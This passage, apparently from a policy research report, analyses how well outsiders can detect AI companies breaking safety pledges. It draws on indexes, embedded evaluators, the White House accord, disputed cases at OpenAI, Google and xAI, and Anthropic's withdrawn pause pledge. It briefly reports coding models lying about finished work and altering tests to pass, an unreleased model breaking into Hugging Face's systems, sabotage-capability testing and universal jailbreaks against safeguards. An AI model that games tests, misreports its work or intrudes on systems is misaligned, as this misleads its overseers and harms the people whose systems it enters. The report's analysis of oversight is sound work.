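The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gave the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The grades therefore partly measure how open a company is with the institute. Like Wang and colleagues' zeros, a low grade can result from silence as well as from poor conduct.

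A low grade also does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. One indicator covers the commitments made in Seoul, but others cover safety benchmarks, military use of AI, lobbying, and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Some companies never made promises about any of these. The expert panel did conclude, however, that several leading developers had weakened their promises to pause.

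Readers can check only part of the Future of Life Institute's grading. The institute publishes the evidence for each company and the answers to its survey, so anyone can look for factual errors. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed or whether an average of C includes both an A and an F. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released a justification and references for all 480 scores, along with the criteria for each indicator.

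OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C in this one, missing a C+ by only 0.02 points. If every expert graded every area and the six areas counted equally, a single expert could have kept OpenAI at C+ by grading it one full letter higher in two areas. The drop is therefore very weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and DeepSeek is far too large to be explained by such a change in one expert's grades.

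The panel's outlook is another reason for caution. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several prominent panel members share its concern. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. A customer who agrees with Mistral could know the company's grade without trusting the company any less.

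Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and said that hardly any company had wanted to take part at first. He is not a neutral witness, but the growth in participation suggests that some companies would rather answer than leave a blank. Better evidence comes from an older index that grades technology companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues report that Kogen interviewed 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about that index and found that it gave social movements information they could use. If AI indexes work similarly, their main audience may be campaigners and journalists, who can put pressure on a company's customers or staff.

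The Index probably widens the detection gap most for conduct that is partly visible. Most people would never compare nine companies' testing reports themselves, but the Index gives them the comparison for free. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, by contrast, users stopped checking on developers when good coverage became too expensive. For conduct that was already visible, the Index makes comparison easier but adds little new evidence. For weight security and internal use, it relies largely on the companies' own accounts. An annual or half-yearly grade also combines so many kinds of conduct that breaking one promise may hardly change it.

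### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with inside access can see more than what a company publishes. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

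A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

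Both arrangements could make hidden conduct much easier to detect, but the public benefits only if the evaluator finds a breach and can describe it clearly enough for readers to recognize. The table applies the formal condition to several cases, again with trust worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. Without an evaluator, a bad signal appears 30 percent of the time after a breach and 10 percent after compliance. In the second and third rows, the evaluator independently finds half of all breaches and never raises a false alarm.

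| Effect of the evaluator | Detection gap | Highest supportable cost |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Its report makes 80 percent of its findings clear | 0.48 | 6.9 |
| Redactions leave only 20 percent of its findings clear | 0.27 | 5.6 |
| It finds no new breaches but clears the company in half of all false alarms | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| It does both, with 80 percent of its findings clear | 0.53 | 7.7 |

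Redacting the name of a test, its date or its result could leave readers unable to tell whether a company broke a promise, while redacting a password or an employee's name would not. Anthropic's right to narrow redactions sounds more limited than OpenAI's right to redact confidential information, which could include most of a finding's specific details. How each company uses its right will matter more than the wording. An evaluator could help readers by stating how much the company removed and whether the removals affected the evaluation's conclusions.

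The fourth row shows the benefit of clearing an honest company after a false alarm. The company's own denial will persuade few people, but a trusted evaluator who has seen the records can confirm that it kept its promise. In this example, clearing the company in half of all false alarms supports a pledge more than finding many breaches and describing them vaguely. The prospect of being cleared also gives an honest developer a selfish reason to let evaluators in.

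Delays weaken the incentive in a more predictable way. If a company releases a major model every six months and delays bad news by one round, its expected loss falls by about 10 percent at a discount factor of 0.9. For a company that expects the contest to end soon and has a discount factor of 0.67, the loss falls by a third. The benefit of slow reporting that Pearce and colleagues found depends on the developer not knowing the early results, so it doesn't apply when the developer reads a report first in order to redact it.

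An agreed scope also creates blind spots, because evaluators whose agreement covers a model's behavior may never see how the company stores the model's weights. Readers who know only that four respected organizations work inside OpenAI may assume that somebody is checking everything. Publishing the scope of each agreement would show them which promises no outside evaluator checks.

Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners omits that METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot send away an examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers. Because Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, ending it would attract attention, especially soon after a critical report, which makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to do so. A less visible change, such as slower answers to METR's questions, would be easier to make without drawing criticism.

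METR also needs an invitation from a company to do this kind of work, and a harsh report on one company might persuade others to keep it out. But inviting METR is valuable to a company only while the public believes METR would report a breach, so METR has a long-term reputation to protect. Working in two rival companies also gives it less reason to please either.

Evaluators need help from employees, who know where to look and which documents are missing. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that the Associated Press reported was partly about contact with METR. The dismissals may make that help harder to get.

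Both arrangements are less than two months old, so it is too soon to know whether they reveal breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Judging by their terms, they offer the largest increase in the detection gap for promises about internal conduct. Anthropic's looks stronger because it limits redaction. OpenAI's involves more organizations, which makes it harder for the company to influence all of them and gives each a chance to notice what the others missed.

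### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could bring outside auditors into companies that have not volunteered for this kind of scrutiny. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company promised to:

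1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing; and
4. assign an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

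The accord includes no penalties, but President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. The accord set no dates, so at first nobody could have accused a company of missing a deadline.

That changed on 3 December, when a government task force met the companies and the White House published deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended the meeting.

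The deadline for boards is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company whose committee meets in March could fairly say it had aimed for January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

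These dates make one part of the accord easy to check. If a company has not named an auditor by January, people can reasonably conclude that it missed the deadline or has something to hide. But hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

Under the new accord, the companies will choose the auditors and, unless somebody else offers, pay them. O'Brien and Miller, two reporters who covered the 2023 commitments, noted that some called for outside oversight without saying who would do it, and that nobody had settled who would hold the companies accountable. The accord settles only who will do the oversight. In Bova et al.'s simulations, auditors stayed careful when they lost money for missing violations, but the accord gives nobody outside the companies the job of imposing that penalty. The board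 committee will judge the auditor's work, and it may prefer an auditor that finds little.

The companies also set much of the standard. An auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls that work as planned could therefore pass and do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so passing at Nvidia may mean something quite different from passing at Google.

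A common standard from a public body would help, and it could come from the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's staff have begun answering informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. The president signed the accord himself, and his administration will look better if the companies appear to comply. Like the British government before the Seoul summit, it may have reasons to overlook a lapse.

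The task force could still demand a lot of developers in private. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how in October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials who learn of a breach this way could press the company to fix it. But unless the officials or the company disclosed the breach, customers, investors and most employees would not know about it, and it would not affect their trust in the company.

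Neither the four commitments as quoted in the press nor the December deadlines include a promise to publish the auditors' findings. The public will probably learn who the auditors are and when the companies hired them, and may learn that a board committee met. The accord therefore does little to directly widen the detection gap for the conduct that matters most, such as weight security and internal use of models. A short public statement from each auditor on which controls it examined, what standard it applied, and whether it found serious failures would do much more.

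The accord may make the most difference at the companies that have done the least. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators and might be able to count them towards the commitment. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, recommended an independent audit at Google DeepMind, and urged Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework. An internal team at xAI would be a real change even if outsiders never saw its work. Outsiders could also get a crude signal without a published report, because they will know to ask why if a publicly named auditor resigns or the company replaces it after a few months.

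## Case reports of disputed breaches

Case reports show what happened to particular promises, which scores and grades rarely do because they combine many. Three well-documented cases involve OpenAI, Google and xAI. Much of the evidence comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' safety policies and keeps a public list of what it considers violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's account of all three. Each company replied that its promise did not require what the critics thought it did.

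### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table in the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model causing harm on its own initiative) for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. That entry contains no further condition, but the neighboring column, which describes the risks, does. According to that column, models able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

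OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. For internal use, it relied on a monitoring system that reviewed activity only after it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

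OpenAI wrote in a note in the public system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its promise, and the business press covered the dispute within five days of the release.

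An OpenAI spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multistage attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of its reasoning between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote in the card that its own attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

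There are at least three ways to read the promise:

| Reading | What OpenAI had to do | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough | Have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | OpenAI does not claim that it did |
| The model must also be autonomous, and OpenAI must be able to rule this out | Have the safeguards unless reliable tests show that the model lacks autonomy | Probably not, since it had no reliable tests |
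| The model must also be autonomous, in OpenAI's best judgment | Judge reasonably from the evidence it has | Probably |

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the first reading was the only natural one. He reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had also found the company's explanation unconvincing. Other parts of the framework partly support OpenAI. A separate table proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. For cybersecurity, that proposal would be redundant if High capability always required such safeguards. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one argument that could show a model is safe, so OpenAI might have satisfied even the strict reading by convincingly showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

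OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but the company was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but did not treat the model as autonomous even though it lacked a reliable test for autonomy. It also published its interpretation on the day of the release, although it could have clarified the framework beforehand.

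The dispute was about more than wording. When Apollo Research tested how well the model could sabotage AI research if instructed to, it scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly, which supports OpenAI's view that the model had little inclination to misbehave.

No public penalty followed. The Midas Project also alleged a breach of California law, but the state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The defense based on autonomy soon became harder to make for newer models. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI also treated as High, solved 5 of Irregular's 11 multistage challenges.

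OpenAI did introduce much stricter monitoring by August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity. It expected staff to pause the work if they could not rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which suggests why a company might put off such a safeguard.

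OpenAI said it made the change because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the level above High. The announcement did not mention the February dispute. The cause is hard to isolate because OpenAI had already promised better monitoring in February and, in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described the measures as part of a broader tightening. Still, the timing suggests that the break-in influenced the company more than the dispute about its framework did.

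### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework, which Gallagher quotes, to repeat its safety evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on difficult problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

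Outsiders could see that performance had improved, but they had no new safety evaluation. thezvi complained that the release came with no safety discussion. For an earlier version of the mode, however, Google DeepMind had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* in August 2025.

When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. Those evaluations had appeared in November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In a second reply, the spokesperson said Google had also "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

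These replies are compatible, since a company can run extra tests even if it considers the old ones sufficient. If the second reply is accurate, Google probably kept the promise that Gallagher quotes, because the quoted words require evaluations and do not mention publishing them. But outsiders could not check what Google had tested or found.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) reports that the upgraded Deep Think was the technical foundation for the new model. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, and that the public was using a frontier model Google had not announced for seven days before the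 release.

That inference is plausible, though two products can share technology without running on the same model. The test scores neither confirm nor refute it, because they compare a slow, intensive mode with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro, and extra computing time could explain part of the difference. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, an increase from 31 to 85 percent is surely material. The promise would then depend on whether a new mode counts as an update to a model.

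Google had faced a similar dispute in 2025 over which kinds of release the promise covered. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March as an experimental release and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics thought the model card was due when the public gained access, while Google treated the experimental version as a step before full release.

The Deep Think dispute had no obvious consequence apart from criticism. The new model card appeared within a week, and Google would presumably have published it anyway. If this was a breach, it ended before most customers could have learned of it, which makes it difficult for them to punish Google by withdrawing trust.

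### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's promise included a number. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, which Gallagher says was six months late. The August version set a limit using MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise indicates is true. By Gallagher's account, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on this test.

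One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. Anyone who knew the limit and the score could see that the model exceeded the limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This makes some sense, because MASK tests what a model tells people, while much of a coding model's work is editing files, and a company could reasonably set different limits for different products. But the limit as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models. xAI could have included one, since it had published the limit only a week earlier, when it must have known that the coding model was nearly ready.

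Honesty also matters in programming. A developer quoted by thezvi complained that GPT-5.3-Codex, like every other model, would lie about finishing work and change tests so its code would pass. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's defense is therefore weaker than OpenAI's, since the only dispute is over an exception that xAI seems not to have written down.

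xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate to fall below the threshold.) Such a narrow pass provides little reassurance. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error at this level would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49 might really be on the other side of the line. A score of 71.9 is much too high for that kind of error to explain.

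Gallagher reports no penalty for xAI. The Future of Life Institute gave the company an F, but that grade came almost a year later and covered many other kinds of conduct.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the breach

In the formal condition for keeping a pledge, the audience is unsure what the developer did. In the OpenAI and xAI cases, outsiders knew most of the important facts but disagreed about what the promise required. In the Google case, outsiders disagreed about what the promise required and also could not confirm which model was running.

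A small change to the keep-or-skip game shows why this matters. Suppose everyone sees what the developer does. A share f of its audience, measured by the value of their trust, reads the pledge strictly and leaves for good after a breach. The rest accept the developer's reading and never leave. A developer that keeps its pledge earns v − c every round. If it breaks the pledge, it earns v at first and (1 − f)v in every later round. Keeping the pledge pays if

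c ≤ vδf.

When trust is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, reputation can give a developer reason to keep a pledge at a cost of up to 9 if the whole audience reads it strictly, 4.5 if half does, and 0.9 if a tenth does. Better monitoring cannot raise these limits, because everyone already sees the developer's conduct. If the strict readers are mostly researchers and campaigners, their share of the audience, f, may be very small, even when they have the better argument.

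A company's denial will not bring people who think a breach likely and people who think it unlikely into agreement. Suppose an innocent company always denies an accusation and a guilty one denies it 90 percent of the time. After a denial, someone who had put the chance of a breach at 80 percent should lower it to 78 percent, and someone who had put it at 20 percent should lower it to 18 percent.

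Whether a developer has kept a commitment can depend on interpretation, even when nobody alleges a breach. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one of its safeguards and found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that worked on all six harmful requests in the test. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. OpenAI judged the testers' six jailbreaks no reason to stop the release, partly because it had other layers of protection. A stricter reader could disagree, but the framework gives no number of successful attacks at which safeguards become insufficient.

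Clearer drafting would prevent some disputes. OpenAI could have put the condition about autonomy in the list of required safeguards, and xAI could have named the products its limit covered. But a framework written a year in advance will always miss some cases, and then it matters who interprets it. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model's release.

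An outside evaluator could do this if the company had to submit its interpretation before seeing the test results. The company would then have less room to choose an interpretation that favored its model. Without such a procedure, the same arguments are likely to recur. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's critics from the February dispute told Fortune (2026) that another OpenAI model, then in internal use, appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical.

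### What case reports leave out

Gallagher concludes from cases like these that companies seem to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases show that companies sometimes interpret their promises in their own favor under commercial pressure, but not how often, because a possible breach is reported only if someone notices it and thinks it worth publicizing.

The following table uses invented numbers to show the problem. Each column describes 100 promises that come due.

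| | Few breaches, often noticed | Many breaches, rarely noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises that critics report | 6 | 5 |
| Kept promises that critics dispute | 4 | 5 |
| **Total reports** | **10** | **10** |
| Broken promises that nobody reports | 14 | 45 |
| Kept promises that nobody disputes | 76 | 45 |

Outsiders would see ten disputes whether companies had broken 20 promises or 50, and they would struggle to tell which of the ten accusations were correct. A watchdog that looks harder will publish more cases even if companies' conduct stays the same.

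The reports also overrepresent companies that make precise promises and disclose a lot. OpenAI published the framework, the High rating and the note that exposed the problem. xAI set a numerical limit, whereas a company that promised only to build "honest" models would have had no limit to exceed. DeepSeek and Mistral scored lower than OpenAI, Google and xAI in the Future of Life Institute's index, but neither is among Gallagher's examples. Her fourth example is Anthropic, which removed its pause pledge instead of disputing its meaning.

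thezvi believed that OpenAI had broken its framework, but also noted that critics were punishing it for making good commitments and admitting it had not met them. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rating GPT-5.3-Codex below High, since it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. If audiences punish a company more for admitting a problem than for staying silent, the next company may choose a lower rating or publish a shorter system card.

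Kept promises get much less attention. OpenAI's system card describes months of work on safeguards against misuse, including tests by outside experts and two governments, but press coverage focused on the missing safeguards. As with the White House scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have done the same work without the pledge.

To estimate how often companies keep their promises, researchers would have to list every occasion when a promise came due and check whether the company kept it. For promises about dangerous capabilities, the list would have to include models that the company rated below the threshold, since a company can avoid an obligation by rating a model too low. Those ratings rarely lead to a dispute, and outsiders may not know that the company found them difficult to decide. An evaluator working inside the company could record them.

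## Pause pledges withdrawn and pauses taken

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, before any model had triggered it. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no pledge required it to. By then OpenAI had paused parts of its training twice.

### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that reached a stated capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, needed a higher level of safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would need.

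Pause pledges allowed for an exception from the start. METR introduced responsible scaling policies in a 2023 post, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR suggested that a developer might continue instead of pausing if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

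The second version of Anthropic's policy included a milder clause. If a rival passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might lower" its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A developer well ahead of its rivals could not have used this clause, but it could still have amended its policy, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026.

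In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict link between capabilities and safeguards moved into the second category, as a recommendation. Three things took the place of the old promise:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals instead of "hard commitments" and will grade its own progress. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of insider threats.
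- **Risk Reports**, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.
- **Outside review** of those reports becomes compulsory only once models reach a very high level of capability. None had reached it in February, though Anthropic was already running pilots.

Anthropic no longer has to stop when a model is high-risk, but if it goes ahead, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation.

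Anthropic released its first roadmap and Risk Report with the new policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), links to a further report dated August 2026. That fits the promised schedule, but a promise to publish reports is much easier to keep than a promise to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, expects a version 4.0 eventually.

### The case for withdrawing the pledge

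Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He argues that a unilateral pause would not make the world safer. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals found it easier to hire and raise money. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors raced ahead.

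Kaplan's claim is stronger than Gan's model supports. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone still reduces the risk, and its rivals slow down too. Karnofsky expects rivals to speed up instead. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so neither prediction has been tested.

He also thinks Anthropic could not have met the later requirements without pausing, possibly for years. People generally took the policy to mean that the next thresholds would require protecting the model weights from government-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Anthropic points out that RAND, a research institute, calls security against the most capable governments "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

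Karnofsky's other main objection is that the pledge interfered with Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls.

The evidence was often ambiguous enough for such pressure to matter. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as lacking autonomy without having a reliable test for autonomy, which suggests that Karnofsky's worry applies beyond Anthropic.

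He credits the old policy with one clear success. Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak for weapons-related requests, which required work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes it would not have managed this without something like the RSP. In his view, the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal, and less from the threat of a pause. The new roadmap also relies on the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and it sets goals that the company thinks it can reach.

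If Karnofsky is right, a pledge can change a developer's conduct even when nobody expects the developer to pause. But his best example is a safeguard Anthropic could afford. He gives no case in which embarrassment alone led the company to give up a model or substantial revenue.

### The case against

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied below Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and had told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some said Anthropic was aiming to withstand government-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka had thought such security unachievable and had predicted that Anthropic would change the requirements before it had to meet them. He also doubts the success with jailbreaks, because he believes about ten hours of work still defeats any model's safeguards.

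Karnofsky agrees that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, conceded that much of the company's early writing and many employees' statements, including his own, made the commitments seem firmer than they were.

Habryka called Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to drop it, but wanted people to hold it accountable for breaking its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticized the change in April 2026, gave Anthropic credit for announcing it early. He objected that others had relied on the promise to pause, and that breaking it would make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. Neither argued that Anthropic should pause simply because it had once said it would.

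Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas replied that he had seen voluntary commitments as a way to make such laws more likely. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, withdrawing the pledge cannot undo all its effects, because governments may no longer be as willing to consider strict laws.

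Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz objects that people's anger at broken commitments enforced them. The formal condition supports Mowshowitz, because a developer whose audience forgives every plausible revision loses nothing by dropping a pledge.

Outsiders have difficulty judging a revision on its merits because the developer usually knows much more about what its tests found and what a pause would cost. A presumption against loosening commitments makes the developer justify the change, but it can also discourage a company from correcting a real mistake.

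Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new policy's emphasis on public reporting, but worried that its lack of fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without ever setting off a warning.

### Revising a pledge and breaking it

Anthropic had always been free to amend the RSP, so the February change did not breach the written policy, although it did breach the commitment as employees had described it to Habryka. The people with the best grounds for complaint are therefore those who relied on assurances that went further than the text.

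Revising a pledge and breaking it also have different costs for the developer. The next table uses the earlier example, in which trust is worth 10 a round, the discount factor is 0.9, keeping the pledge normally costs 1, and an honest developer faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each round. In this case, a new model reaches the threshold and a pause would cost 10.

| What the developer does | Expected loss |
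|---|---|
| Pauses | 10 |
| Releases the model in open breach of the pledge | 38.4 |
| Rates this model below the threshold, raising the chance of a bad signal from 10 to 12 percent | 0.9 |
| Does the same with every later model | 4.1 |
| Withdraws the pledge beforehand, and a tenth of its audience leaves for good | 4.3 |
| Withdraws the pledge beforehand, and a quarter of its audience leaves for good | 10.7 |

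Openly breaking the pledge is by far the worst choice for a developer that cares only about its payoff. Giving a single false rating reduces its payoff least, which creates the pressure Karnofsky describes. Withdrawing the pledge reduces its payoff less than pausing does, unless the developer loses almost a quarter of its audience, weighted by the value of their trust.

A company may revise its policy openly because it is honest or because it can see that the pledge will soon become a burden. A developer loses more by withdrawing openly than by giving one false rating. But if it expects all its later models to exceed the threshold, it would have to keep rating them falsely, and at these numbers it would lose about as much as by withdrawing.

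Anthropic revised its policy before it had declared any model to be over the higher thresholds, and that timing counts in its favor. But its leaders already thought models might cross those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky wrote that the last possible moment for a change could come "relatively soon".

The employee leading work on Anthropic's policy had been pushing since February 2025 to remove the pledge. For a year, new recruits could still rely on the published pledge. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by announcing early that the pledge was under review.

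Whether a revision strengthens or weakens a commitment matters, as well as when it is made. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its upcoming model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On timing alone, that looks worse than Anthropic's change. But OpenAI was also adding safeguards and holding back work at the time, so the timing does not prove that it meant to escape an obligation.

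A rational observer should count a withdrawn pledge against a developer, though less than a broken one. Suppose the observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that a developer would pause if its pledge required it. Suppose also that 20 percent of developers that would pause withdraw the pledge early because they find faults in it, while 50 percent of developers that would not pause withdraw it early. After a withdrawal, the observer should lower the estimate to 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but any observer who thinks that unwilling developers withdraw more often should lower the estimate.

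In Anthropic's case, observers also have the company's reasons. Karnofsky wrote that slowing down enough to meet the higher security requirements would be a bad idea for Anthropic while others kept going, and that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. These statements are direct evidence of what Anthropic would have done, and much stronger evidence than the withdrawal itself.

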